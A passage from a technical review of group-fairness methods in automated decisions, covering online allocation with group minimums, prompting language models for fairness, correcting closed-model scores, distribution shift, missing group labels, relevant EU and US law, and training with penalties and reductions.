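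The simplest version of their method accepts the first arrivals from each group, whatever their value to the organisation, until that group has its minimum. It then offers the remaining places to anyone whose value exceeds a threshold, which rises as places run out. Suppose a bank can make ten loans and reserves three for each of two groups. It lends to the first three applicants from each group and saves the last four loans for applicants above the threshold. If someone belongs to several groups, accepting them counts toward each group's minimum.

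This method needs no reference sample or batch. It uses the applicant's value and group labels, a count of past acceptances, and the lowest and highest values possible in each group. Its guarantee holds as soon as enough people from each group have applied, not only in the long run.

However, meeting a minimum number for each group does not guarantee demographic parity. If 100 people apply from group a and ten from group b, and the bank lends to five from each, it has met both minimums while approving 5% of one group and 50% of the other. Zargari and colleagues offer a second criterion based on the total value each group receives, partly because the minimums have no effect once the organisation has met them.

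Accepting the first arrivals can reduce the total value of the loans. Suppose the first three applicants from each group are worth 1 to the bank and many later ones are worth 5. With hindsight, the bank could have made ten loans worth 50 in total, and still have met both minimums if the later applicants came from both groups. The method can achieve at most 26, from six loans worth 1 and four worth 5. Zargari and colleagues choose the thresholds to minimise the worst possible ratio of the hindsight total to the method's total, and prove that no deterministic method can achieve a better ratio. They also give a randomised version that has the best ratio of any method and accepts the same first arrivals.

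The order of arrival matters here too, but this time it favours early applicants. Someone worth 1 gets a loan as the second applicant from group b but may well be refused as the fourth. *Online Allocation with Multi-Class Arrivals* (Zargari, Nekouyan Jazi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on divisible resources, acknowledges that final decisions about early arrivals can be unfair to later ones with the same value. It also reviews work on "time fairness", which requires that arrival time make no difference. A single fixed threshold achieves this when the decision-maker knows the distribution of values beforehand. In the online knapsack problem, where the decision-maker knows much less about who will arrive, researchers have proved that no useful method can guarantee it.

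## Asking a language model for group fairness

A large language model can also make predictions about people. A bank can turn an applicant's record into text, such as "age: 42; occupation: manager", and ask the model whether the applicant will repay. To request group fairness, the bank can add a sentence such as "ensure demographic parity" to the prompt, which is much less work than fitting thresholds or assembling batches.

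A request for group fairness gives the model little to act on if the prompt describes only one applicant. The bank calculated its group thresholds from each group's distribution of scores, but the prompt contains no such distribution and no record of other decisions. The model may have learned general statistics about the groups in training, and these may suggest treating group b more leniently. But they aren't enough to determine how much more leniently, because that depends on how this model scores this bank's applicants.

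A rule satisfies demographic parity in every possible population only if it gives everyone the same chance of approval, whatever their file contains. Any other rule fails, for example, in a population where everyone in group a has a file with a high chance of approval and everyone in group b has a file with a lower one. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) reports a similar result in its income test. When the prompt had no labelled examples, the pretrained models predicted the same class for everyone, so the racial gaps were negligible and accuracy was no better than chance. Adding examples raised accuracy and introduced racial gaps in every model.

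### Instructions attached to one comment at a time

*Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (Atwood, Scherrer and colleagues, 2024) tested how PaLM 2 S, a Google model from 2023, judged whether online comments were toxic. It grouped the comments by the identities they mentioned, such as a religion. To be fair, the model had to wrongly mark harmless comments as toxic at the same rate in every group, which is equal opportunity if not being marked toxic counts as the favourable outcome. Without a fairness instruction, this error was 89% more common for comments that mentioned Muslims, and 48% more common for comments that mentioned Jews, than for comments that mentioned Christians.

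The researchers tried three additions to the prompt. The first was "Please be as fair as possible when making a decision." In the other two, they asked for fairness on comments about religion or about the particular group, such as Jewish people. None of the additions closed the gap, and the error rates for the Muslim and Jewish groups remained about 40% above the Christian group's. Some wordings slightly improved the classifier but left the disparity high, while others reduced the disparity but made the classifier worse.

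Atwood and colleagues point out that every comment comes with the same prompt, although group fairness applies to a whole set of comments. Examples of fair decisions wouldn't help either, because a single decision can't be group-fair or group-unfair.

Two other remedies did better, and both took their information about the population from a training set of about 405,000 comments with labels for toxicity and identity:

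- A small correction model adjusts the language model's log-odds of "Yes" and "No". Its training balances staying close to the original predictions against a penalty for differences between groups. It reduced the disparity without a severe loss of performance, and it needs no group labels in use.
- A separate classifier uses the language model's internal activations as its input, with the same kind of penalty in training. This generally gave a better trade-off than post-processing the same kind of classifier, but it requires access to the activations, which companies often withhold.

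A correction fitted to PaLM 2 S also reduced the disparity in the larger PaLM 2 L, but performance fell more. Both remedies let the user vary the weight of the penalty, but a sentence in a prompt has no such setting.

The study tested only a few handwritten prompts on a model that is now old. Newer models may well follow such instructions better, but a prompt that contains only one comment still doesn't show them the others.

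### Twelve people in one prompt

Chhikara, Vedula and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Fairness*, respond to this problem by putting several people in the same prompt. The October 2026 version of the paper presents their method, FABLE:

1. Describe 12 people in one prompt, including their group labels, and add an instruction that defines the fairness requirement.
2. Submit the same 12 people in five different orders, because a person's position in the list may affect the answer.
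3. Give each person the majority answer.

The tests used three lightweight models, Mistral Small, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. The datasets were Adult, with sex as the protected attribute; COMPAS, with race; and self-reported law school applications, with applicants grouped as African American or not. The instructions covered demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds and equal accuracy. Every combination of model, dataset and fairness criterion ran with and without labelled examples, for a total of 72 tests.

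The fairness score is the share of batches in which the two groups' rates of positive predictions differ by at most 0.2. The printed formula omits the absolute value, but the description refers to the difference between the groups. The table averages over the models and the four definitions.

| Dataset | No examples: no instruction | With instruction | Examples: no instruction | With instruction |
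|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| COMPAS | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Law school | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

The instruction improved the fairness score but reduced accuracy in all 72 combinations. Without examples, average accuracy fell from 0.678 to about 0.58, or about one more mistake per batch of 12. A further prompt asking the model to check its answers against the definition raised the fairness score in 65 of the 72 cases, from 0.599 to 0.638 on average.

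### What the FABLE scores measure

The argument for FABLE is that a batch supplies group information that a single-person prompt lacks. The experiments don't test this, because the baseline uses the same batches of 12 without the fairness sentence, and no run presents people one at a time. The 72 improvements are therefore evidence only that adding the sentence helps. They also share 18 baselines, so they aren't fully independent.

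Each batch has three people from every combination of group and true outcome, for example three women with high incomes, three women without, and the same for men. A deployed system can't build such batches because the true outcomes aren't available at prediction time. Even if the four combinations were equally common, a random batch of 12 would contain exactly three of each only about 2% of the time.

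In a balanced batch, a perfectly accurate classifier makes three positive predictions in each group and satisfies all four definitions. Accuracy and fairness therefore don't conflict in these batches, though they can when a bank wants demographic parity and its groups repay at different rates. Yet the instruction led the models to move towards equal rates by making more mistakes, even though correcting their existing mistakes would also have equalised the rates.

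The score is also easy to reach by chance. With six people per group, a difference of one positive prediction is a gap of 0.17, which passes, and a difference of two is a gap of 0.33, which fails. Tossing a fair coin for each person would pass in 61% of batches. Without an instruction, the models scored well below that on COMPAS and the law school data, so they probably favoured one group, and the instruction reduced this. But the average score with an instruction was 0.585 without examples and 0.613 with them, about the same as tossing a coin.

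Mistral Small's average fairness score on the Adult data, 0.786, was the highest for any model on any dataset. Its accuracy was 0.557, and its F1 score, which combines the precision and recall of positive predictions, was only 0.277. In balanced batches, where half the people had high incomes, those averages imply that the model predicted a high income for only about one person in nine. Predicting a high income for one person in nine at random would give a fairness score of about 0.85.

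Chhikara and colleagues conclude that the models follow demographic parity more consistently than the other definitions. However, the score compares only rates of positive predictions, so it tests demographic parity whichever definition the prompt contains. A model that achieved equalised odds could fail this test in batches where outcomes differ between groups. The prompt for equalised odds also asks only for equal false positive rates, which is half of the definition.

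Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, measured how much balanced test data can matter. They tested eight methods of choosing examples for GPT-4o mini on the Adult data, with one person to classify per prompt. The average gap in positive predictions was 0.05 on balanced test sets and 0.13 on samples with the natural proportions, an increase of 138%. Some of this is unavoidable, because even a perfect classifier has a gap when the groups' true rates differ. The gap in true positive rates, which would be zero for a perfect classifier, grew by 50%. These increases suggest that results from balanced batches understate both gaps.

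### Pairs that differ in one attribute

FABLE did much better on individual fairness. Each prompt contained a person, a near-copy with the group label changed or removed, and an instruction to treat the two alike. The score is the share of pairs with matching answers. When the label was changed and the prompt included no examples, the instruction raised the score from 0.62 to 0.99 on Adult, from 0.71 to 1.00 on COMPAS and from 0.86 to 1.00 on the law school data. After the model checked its own answers, every configuration scored 1.00. Accuracy rose in 18 comparisons and fell in 18.

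Chhikara and colleagues suggest that group fairness is harder because it involves coordinating many decisions. The pairs also put everything relevant in the prompt, since the two files that should get the same answer appear side by side. In practice, the prompt would never include the near-copy, and matching answers within one prompt don't guarantee that two similar people would get the same answer in separate prompts.

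Passing such a test also gives little information about group rates. The bank's single cut-off gave identical applicants identical answers but still approved 60% of group a and 40% of group b. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), which audited hiring models using altered English-language CVs, acknowledges that its experiments measure how models respond to the alterations, not disparate impact on real applicant pools.

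### Choosing the examples in the prompt

Labelled examples in a prompt can give a language model some information about the population. The model uses them without changing its parameters, which is called in-context learning. In the income test of *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, fairness varied more with the method of selecting examples than with the model.

*Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues, 2024) selects the examples in the prompt for one person at a time. The method takes similar records from the person's own group and sets the share of positive examples separately for women and men. If the model makes too few positive predictions for women, the women's prompts can include more positive examples. The researchers tried six shares for each sex, giving 36 combinations. Each prediction then needs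 only one person's record and group label, but finding a good combination requires prediction rates for a whole set of people.

Cherepanova and colleagues also used measured rates to improve the instruction. A language model proposes a fairness sentence, the researchers run it on a set of people, and the model receives the resulting rates (0.23 for women and 0.35 for men in one example) before it proposes another. After 100 rounds, the chosen sentence reflects a population even though each prompt describes one person. They report that their methods improved demographic parity while keeping performance high. But they had only 50 labelled records for validation, so they measured parity on the test set when they selected prompts. The chosen prompts may therefore do worse on new people.

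Chhikara, Ghosh and Chakraborty (2025), in *SMITE*, choose one set of examples for a whole batch. For each person in the batch, they find the most similar training record from the same group and use it as a stand-in, because its true outcome is known. The method then looks for examples that minimise

α × (error rate on the stand-ins) + (1 − α) × (gap in positive predictions between the stand-ins' groups)

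where the user chooses α. It starts with one further similar record per person. In each round, it finds the person whose examples work worst on the stand-ins and adds another similar record for that person. The set with the lowest total goes into the final prompt. The population comes from both the batch and the training data, and a small batch gives a noisy estimate of the gap. The paper reports better accuracy and fairness than its baselines with four language models.

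The evidence from natural test data is less encouraging. Li and colleagues compared their eight example-based methods with eight established fairness methods for ordinary classifiers, on six tasks from three datasets. The table shows the average gap in positive predictions.

| Task | Established methods | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.108 | 0.154 |
| Adult, race | 0.060 | 0.106 |
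| COMPAS, sex | 0.127 | 0.131 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.116 | 0.389 |
| Credit default, sex | 0.012 | 0.037 |
| Credit default, age | 0.035 | 0.068 |

The established methods were also more accurate on average in every task. On Adult, they kept their overall advantage when GPT-5 and three other stronger models replaced GPT-4o mini.

Choosing examples the same way can have very different effects. One method uses 16 examples, half from each group and half with positive labels. On COMPAS, it left a gap of 0.015 between the sexes but 0.551 between the races. A balanced set of examples contains no information about how the model's predictions are distributed, so someone still has to measure the gap afterwards.

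Sixteen examples are also a small part of the available data. Fine-tuning, which updates a model's parameters, can use the whole training set. Li and colleagues combined fine-tuning with established ways of repairing the training data and cut the average gap in positive predictions by 42% compared with the example-based methods. But this combination was never significantly fairer than the established methods on ordinary classifiers.

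### Correcting a closed model's scores

The owner of a closed model releases only its outputs, so users may be unable to fine-tune it or use its internal activations. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (Xian, Wan and Zhao, 2025) uses the probabilities that some closed models attach to their answers. A bank using this method would ask the model whether each applicant will repay, which group the applicant is from if they repay, and which group if they default.

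Suppose the model gives a 0.6 chance of repayment, a 0.7 chance of group a if the person repays, and a 0.4 chance of group a if the person defaults. Multiplying these gives four probabilities:

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Repays | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Defaults | 0.16 | 0.24 |

Logistic regression corrects the four numbers using labelled records, and a standard fairness algorithm then learns a decision rule from the corrected numbers. In theory, the best fair rule depends only on accurate versions of these probabilities. For a new applicant, the bank asks the model the same three questions and applies the rule. It uses the model's guess instead of the applicant's group label, and it doesn't need anyone else's data.

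The labelled sample represents the population. The experiments used 2,000 training records each for Adult and COMPAS, and 10,000 or 20,000 for each of three other datasets, plus more records for choosing settings. The method generally gave better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness than the uncorrected predictions, both for GPT-4o and for three open models.

Its main advantage is with small samples. On Adult, with fewer than 1,000 training records, it did better on demographic parity and equalised odds than rules trained on the original 97 columns or on the thousands of numbers in an open model's internal representation. With four numbers per person, there is little to overfit but also little more to learn from a larger sample. Its results levelled off as the sample grew, while the other two approaches kept improving.

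Xian and colleagues also tried leaving out the questions about group, which usually made the results worse. It did no harm on COMPAS, where the model guessed race with a balanced accuracy of only about 66%. It also did no harm on a dataset of biographies with 28 occupations, because the occupation predictions alone identified the person's sex with a balanced accuracy of 88%.

### Setting a target for generated images

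Image generators raise a related problem when a prompt such as "a doctor" doesn't specify what the person looks like. A bank can't choose who applies, but an image generator creates the people it shows, so it can produce a set of images to match target group proportions.

*Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) lets the user choose the target: equal shares, the user's own proportions, or statistics that GPT-4o retrieves, with sources and a confidence estimate. If the statistics are missing or unreliable, the system defaults to equal shares of six skin types. It writes a separate prompt for each subgroup and divides the images between them, instead of putting the percentages in one prompt and relying on the generator to follow them. A set of 50 images with three equal subgroups would have 16 or 17 from each prompt. For a single image, the system could draw the subgroup at random, using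 the target proportions as probabilities.

The main test used Realistic Vision, a version of the Stable Diffusion image generator, to make headshots for 30 occupations. For high-status jobs such as doctor, the two darkest of the six skin types made up under 2% of the original images and 30% with the equal target. A second measure grouped skin types into light, medium and dark, and added up the squared differences between each group's share and one third. Its average fell from 0.129, equivalent to shares of about 60%, 30% and 10%, to 0.030, or about 46%, 32% and 22%. Images from three other generators also moved closer to equal shares.

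Of three earlier methods, one reached 0.086 and the other two were worse than no intervention, at 0.335 and 0.378. Nizam and Davis attribute those failures to the generator's uneven response to descriptions of skin, since asking for dark skin changes the images a lot while asking for light skin changes them very little. Dividing the images between prompts fixes how many requests each subgroup gets, but the results also depend on whether the generator follows each request. In the occupation tests, the requests used labels such as race while the measurements used skin tone, so even a generator that followed every request might not produce equal shares of light, medium and dark skin.

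## When the reference population is missing or unlike the people being scored

The group thresholds of 0.70 and 0.56 approve 30% of each group when scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in group a and from 0 to 0.8 in group b. If the bank opens a branch in another town, where group a is the same but group b's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 0.6, the 0.56 threshold approves only 0.04 / 0.6, or 6.7%, of group b, against 30% of group a. The rule can still score a single applicant there, but it guaranteed equal approval rates only for the first town.

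To get back to 30%, the bank needs group b's new score distribution, which puts the threshold at 70% of 0.6, or 0.42. It doesn't need anyone's repayment record or the size of either group. (It would need some scores from group a to find out that group a hadn't changed.)

Rank mapping fails in the same way. With the old reference sample, the top scorer in group b at the new branch has a rank of 0.75, so nobody in the group can receive more than 0.675, while group a's adjusted scores still go up to 0.9. Replacing group b's stored ranks is enough to restore parity, because everyone then receives 0.9 times their rank again. If the groups are still equally large, averaging the new scores would give 0.8 times the rank, so the old common distribution is out of date. Using it reduces accuracy but keeps the gap at zero.

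Equalised odds is much harder to repair. The bank needs separate score distributions for group b's repayers and defaulters, and it can't tell the two apart until the loans have ended. It never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and at the new branch these include everyone in group b with a score below 0.56. A new ROC curve for group b can also move the point that both groups can reach, and then group a's thresholds have to change too.

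### Too few local scores, or the wrong ones

When the branch opens, the bank has no local scores. It can keep the old threshold of 0.56 or, if it can get the town's past applications, run them through the model first to set a new one. Even a few local scores help in this example. A threshold based on ten local members of group b would typically miss the 30% target by about 13 percentage points, compared with 23 for the old threshold. But the bank can't know that the old threshold is so far off until it has local scores, and if the two towns were alike, switching to a threshold based on ten local scores would replace a good estimate with a bad one.

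The wait is longer for rare groups. If group b makes up 2% of applicants, the bank needs about 500 applicants to collect ten scores from the group and 5,000 to collect a hundred. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) simulated after-the-fact corrections to software that flags students as at risk, and found that the corrections were unstable for small groups. Some also went in the wrong direction, because the methods assumed that a group was disadvantaged without checking. The bank's lower threshold for group b rests on a similar assumption. At a branch where both groups' scores run from 0 to 1, the bank would approve 44% of group b and 30% of group a, and a single cut-off would have been fairer.

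Applicants also select themselves. Suppose the bank took its original reference sample from everyone in the first town, and people in group b with scores below 0.4 don't apply. The applicants from group b then score between 0.4 and 0.8, and the threshold of 0.56 approves 60% of them, twice the rate for group a. Only half of group b applied, so the bank has approved 30% of the whole group. If everyone in group a applied, demographic parity holds across the town but not among applicants. Re-estimating the threshold from applicants gives 0.68, which approves 30% of group b's applicants but only 15% of the group. The bank has to decide which population it owes parity to, since data can't settle that, and take its reference sample from that population.

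### When the share of repayers changes

Asiaee and Aryan study a milder shift, which changes only the share of repayers in each group, so a rule that satisfies equalised odds continues to do so. They prove that a threshold rule with any predictive value can satisfy demographic parity before and after the change only if the groups' repayment rates move in one particular ratio. For the single cut-off on the twenty applicants, an extra percentage point of repayers raises the approval rate by 0.4 points in group a and 0.8 in group b, so group a's repayment rate would have to change by twice as much as group b's.

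The new branch can't be a case of this shift. In the first town, a quarter of group b scored above 0.6. A different mix of repayers and defaulters could reduce that share, but not to zero unless one of the two classes was missing from the group. So scores alone can sometimes rule out the assumption, and the bank then has no reason to expect its old error rates to hold.

Where the assumption holds, Asiaee and Aryan restore demographic parity without any new outcomes. Their method estimates each group's new repayment rate from its scores, uses that rate to correct everyone's predicted probability, and chooses thresholds that equalise approval rates. On simulated data, the gap in approval rates was 0.106 without adaptation, 0.020 with the full method, and 0.023 with new thresholds but no correction. The correction shifts everyone in a group by the same amount on the log-odds scale, so the top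 30% of the group are the same people with or without it. The correction is useful mainly for estimating how accurate the rule will be at different approval rates.

They also resampled the Adult data so that 15% of one group and 40% of the other were high earners. The method cut the parity gap from 0.189 to 0.013, and accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%. With shares of 8% and 45%, the gap fell from 0.216 to 0.006. The unadapted model apparently had no parity constraint, so the gaps before adaptation combine its original unfairness with the effect of the shift. In the simulation, enforcing parity also raised the equalised-odds gap from 0.029 to about 0.15.

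### Moving a model between US states

In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) used American Community Survey records from every US state to train a model in one state to predict whether people earned over $50,000. They set group thresholds that gave demographic parity by race in that state, then applied the model and thresholds to the other 49. The parity gap varied substantially from state to state, and a rule that met the constraint in the training state could violate it in others. Accuracy could also rise or fall.

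Using a model in later years did less damage than using it in other places. Ding and colleagues fitted a model to the whole country in 2014, and through 2018 its gap between groups stayed nearly the same, with or without a correction, while its accuracy fell slightly. They don't settle why. The five years included no recession, which makes them a mild test, and changes in individual states may cancel out in a national figure.

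They also compared one national rule with a separate rule for each state. Each gap below is the nationwide difference, in percentage points, between white and Black people's rates of positive predictions.

| | National rule: accuracy | Gap | State rules: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 81.7% | 17.7 | 82.8% | 16.9 |
| Group thresholds | 79.2% | 0.3 | 80.2% | −0.6 |

National and state thresholds both come close to parity nationally, and the state thresholds are a percentage point more accurate. But national thresholds can leave large gaps within a state. State thresholds leave a national gap that depends on where each group lives, just as the gap across all of a bank's batches combined depends on who is in each batch.

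The same paper gives a reason to be cautious about the Adult data, the source of many of the results quoted so far. The dataset's $50,000 income threshold was the 76th percentile of US incomes in 1994, but the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. With a threshold near $25,000, achieving parity reduces accuracy considerably more.

Newer evidence is more limited. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) trained classifiers on 20,000 Californians to predict public health insurance coverage, and tested them on 5,000 people from each of eight states. Its method had the best F1 score in five states but did poorly in Florida, Georgia and Texas, where coverage is much lower. Those poor results are failures of accuracy and provide little evidence about parity. Three other fairness methods gave results close to an ordinary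 classifier's in every state, including California, so differences from the training population can't explain their lack of effect.

Limits on the acceptable gap also transfer poorly between populations. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026), which covers audits of decisions about people in different places, argues that an auditor who borrows a numerical limit from another population is working under distribution shift. Location predicts protected status better in some places than in others. The paper proposes that regulators standardise the procedure instead of the number, and compare each measured disparity with what a fair system would produce in the population under audit.

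### Gaps that grow without any shift

A gap can reappear even when the new people come from the same population as the reference sample, because thresholds that give exact parity in a small sample don't give exact parity in the full population.

In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in neural networks on the COMPAS data. Gaps were smaller on the training records than on test records, and the difference was largest when training data were scarce. Some penalties for unfairness reduced this difference slightly, and others as much as doubled it.

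They prove an upper bound on the average difference for demographic parity. It grows with the amount of information that the trained model carries about its particular training records, and with

1 / (n_a + 2) + 1 / (n_b + 2)

where n_a and n_b are the numbers of records from each group. For 500 records from each group the sum is 0.004. For 950 and 50 it is 0.020, so the bound is five times as large with the same total, other things being equal. The bound for equalised odds depends on the smallest combination of group and outcome, which for a bank might be the handful of defaulters in its smaller group.

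This suggested a simple remedy, drawing half of every training batch from each group. The finished model still scores people one at a time. The table shows gaps on COMPAS test data for three penalties, with gender as the protected attribute. DiffDP penalises the gap directly, while HSIC and Prejudice Remover penalise statistical dependence between predictions and group.

| Penalty | Training batches | 250 records | 1,000 records | 2,500 records |
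|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDP | Ordinary | 0.056 | 0.035 | 0.026 |
| DiffDP | Balanced | 0.042 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| HSIC | Ordinary | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.098 |
| HSIC | Balanced | 0.059 | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| Prejudice Remover | Ordinary | 0.128 | 0.138 | 0.136 |
| Prejudice Remover | Balanced | 0.106 | 0.125 | 0.126 |

Laakom and colleagues describe the improvement as an order of magnitude. That is about right for the first two penalties with 2,500 records, but far too high for the third. Overfitting probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. A gap due to overfitting should shrink as the training data grow, but with ordinary batches, HSIC's gap hardly changes when the data grow tenfold. Balanced batches may help mainly by making the penalty's estimate of the gap more accurate at each training step.

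More data can't remove a gap that exists in the population. Ding and colleagues trained uncorrected models on 49,531 records from 1994 and on 1.6 million from 2018. The difference in true positive rates between white and Black people was 11.5 percentage points with the 1994 data and 14.8 with the 2018 data.

### A guarantee for any mix of groups

Taturyan and colleagues seek a guarantee that holds at deployment without knowledge of the deployed population. They assume that each group keeps the same distribution of features and outcomes, and that only its share of the population changes, which leaves the gap itself unchanged. Their method adds control of the overall approval rate, which it tries to keep near a target, t, whatever the mix:

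1. Choose a range for group b's share, such as 0.1 to 0.9.
2. Train a set of classifiers (30 in the experiments), each on the same records with weights that imitate a different share.
3. Average the classifiers' predictions, with the weights that minimise an upper bound on the error while keeping the mean of (overall rate − t)² across the range at or below a limit, δ.

That mean equals the variance of the approval rate across mixes plus the squared distance between the average rate and t. The variance is zero only if the gap is zero, so one constraint covers both aims.

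If σ is the standard deviation of the shares in the range, and sampling error is small enough to ignore, the theorem limits the gap to √δ / σ. It also keeps the overall rate at any share π in the range within

√δ × (1 + |π − average share| / σ)

of the target. For shares spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, σ is 0.23. Setting δ to 0.0004 keeps the approval rate typically within two percentage points of the target. The theorem then allows a gap of up to 8.7 points, and a deviation from the target of up to 5.5 points at either end of the range. A bank that cares mostly about the gap would need a much smaller δ.

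The assumption doesn't hold in most of the cases described above. At the new branch, group b's scores have changed. A group's distribution also changes when its low scorers don't apply or when repayment rates change. An alternative is to guard against every distribution within some distance of the training data. But Taturyan and colleagues point out that a distance large enough to cover big changes in the mix of groups also allows arbitrary changes within groups, which makes the worst-case bound almost uninformative.

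In their largest test, they trained on California income data and predicted for 11 other states. Their method's positive prediction rate stayed closer to the target than the other methods' rates, but it still varied with the share of white residents. They attribute this variation to the states differing in more than group proportions. On the Adult data, their method lost more accuracy than its competitors when it enforced tight demographic parity.

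### Missing group labels

Re-estimating a threshold for group b requires knowing who is in group b. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) surveys why organisations often lack this information. Privacy law restricts collection, and people decline to disclose their group, for example because they fear discrimination when applying for a job in a field dominated by the other sex. Those who do disclose it are another self-selected sample.

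The usual substitute is a proxy, a guess from other data. Suppose the bank's guesses are right for 80% of people in each group, whatever their score, and the groups are equally large. In the first town, the bank sets thresholds of 0.67 for people it labels a and 0.58 for people it labels b, which approves 30% of each. But it has approved 35% of the actual group a and 25% of the actual group b. A single cut-off would have approved 38% and 22%, so the proxy removes only about a third of the gap. An auditor using the same guesses would underestimate the single cut-off's gap as 9 points instead of 16. When the errors are related to people's scores, a proxy can also overstate a gap.

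In the United States, a common proxy for race, called BISG, combines surname and location. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) uses it to measure fairness among a service's members and lists several weaknesses. The estimates come from US Census tables instead of the service's own members, and their errors carry through to the measured gaps. People whose name and address aren't typical of any one group get nearly equal probabilities for all of them. The method is also hard to extend to the EU, which lacks comparable tables. Probabilities can still be informative about averages over many people, but a 50% chance of membership in each group does little to help a bank choose between 0.70 and 0.56 for one applicant.

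Some methods surveyed by Wang and colleagues avoid labels by improving results for whichever people the model serves worst. This is a different goal from group fairness, and Wang and colleagues warn that the worst-served people may just be misclassified cases, with no disadvantaged community among them.

### What the law allows

EU data protection law gives extra protection to special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin and religion but not sex or age. *Article 4a* of the EU AI Act now lets providers of high-risk AI systems "exceptionally" process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* introduced the article, and the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The law firm DLA Piper stresses that providers must meet all the safeguards. One is that bias can't be effectively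 detected and corrected using other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the political agreement behind the amendments also covered systems that aren't high-risk.

A bank can therefore have a legal basis for using ethnicity records to measure a gap or fit a correction. That basis may not extend to asking every new applicant's ethnicity to pick a threshold. Even where the bank may process the data, discrimination law governs whether it may treat two people differently because of it. In its 2011 Test-Achats judgment, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums. Rank mapping by sex would give a man and a woman with identical files different premiums, so it would probably meet the same objection.

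US credit law is even more restrictive. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex and several other characteristics. Lenders generally may not ask about most of these, though mortgage lenders must record some of them for monitoring. A bank that approves applicants of one race with a score of 0.60 but refuses applicants of another race with the same score is treating them differently on a prohibited basis.

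The act does allow special purpose credit programs, which can direct loans to disadvantaged groups, but a rule the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued on 22 April 2026 sharply narrows them. It bars for-profit lenders from using certain protected characteristics to define who qualifies (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). NCLC, a consumer law centre, considers such programs practically finished for those lenders (*CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*).

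The rule, in effect since 21 July 2026, also interprets the act as creating no liability for disparate impact, where neutral practices put a protected group at a disadvantage. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may disagree. For now, US lenders have less legal reason to look for gaps between groups and fewer lawful ways to use group labels to close them.

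The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 explicitly forbids employers from adjusting hiring test scores, or using different cut-off scores, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. That wording describes both rank mapping and group thresholds.

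## Rules that use only the individual's own features

A bank barred from using an applicant's race to make a decision may still be able to use race records in training. Several methods use group labels to fit a rule, then score each applicant from that applicant's features alone.

### Training with a penalty

The simplest of these methods adds a penalty for unfairness to the training objective, which becomes

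average prediction loss + λ × fairness penalty

where the bank chooses the weight λ. A penalty makes a gap expensive without ruling it out. Suppose the original gap in approval rates is 0.2, and closing g of it adds g² to the prediction loss. If the penalty is the square of the remaining gap, the best compromise leaves a gap of 0.2 / (1 + λ). That is 0.1 when λ is 1 and 0.02 when λ is 9, and it never reaches zero. Penalising the gap itself instead of its square would close it completely at any weight of 0.4 or more. But a real bank doesn't know how the loss responds to a smaller gap, so it has to find the weight by trial and error.

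Because decisions change abruptly at the cut-off, developers often penalise a smooth substitute for the gap in decisions, such as the correlation between score and group. The substitute can be zero while approval rates differ, as in the batch where both groups had the same average score. Agarwal and colleagues object that guarantees for such relaxed constraints typically need strong assumptions about the data. A penalty that works on the training records can also fail on new ones, as happened in the tests of the fairness layer.

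### Reductions: changing what each mistake costs

Agarwal and colleagues constrain approval rates directly. Their method, called reductions, turns fair training into a series of ordinary training runs that penalize some mistakes more than others.

Suppose the groups are equally large, group a has the higher approval rate, and every mistake normally costs 1. The method might charge 0.2 for approving anyone in group a and give a credit of 0.2 for approving anyone in group b. Refusing a repayer in group a still costs 1, but approving one now costs 0.2, so the right decision saves only 0.8. Working out the other cases gives a weight for each kind of record:

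| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Would default | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Any training algorithm that accepts weighted records can use these weights, and it doesn't need to know what they are for. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Start with no charges.
2. Train a classifier with the current weights.
3. Compare each group's approval rate on the training data with the overall rate, and adjust the charges against whichever group is too far above it.
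4. Repeat until neither a different classifier nor different charges would improve the result by more than a small amount, ν.

The finished system keeps all the classifiers and picks one at random for each prediction, so two identical applicants can get different answers. Agarwal and colleagues also describe a version that tries a grid of penalties and keeps a single classifier. This version works well with two groups. With four, the grid needs three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalised odds, which they consider too much computation.

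The guarantee allows for error from sampling and from stopping early. Stopping early adds at most (1 + 2ν) / B to the fairness violation, where B is a cap on the total penalty. With B at 100 and ν at 0.01, that is about 0.01, but the theorem's limit on the number of training runs is then about 2.6 billion. In practice, people stop far sooner and rely on measuring the result. The tolerance users enter limits the distance between a group's rate and the overall rate, so two groups can differ by twice that number, as *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on fairness methods, points out.

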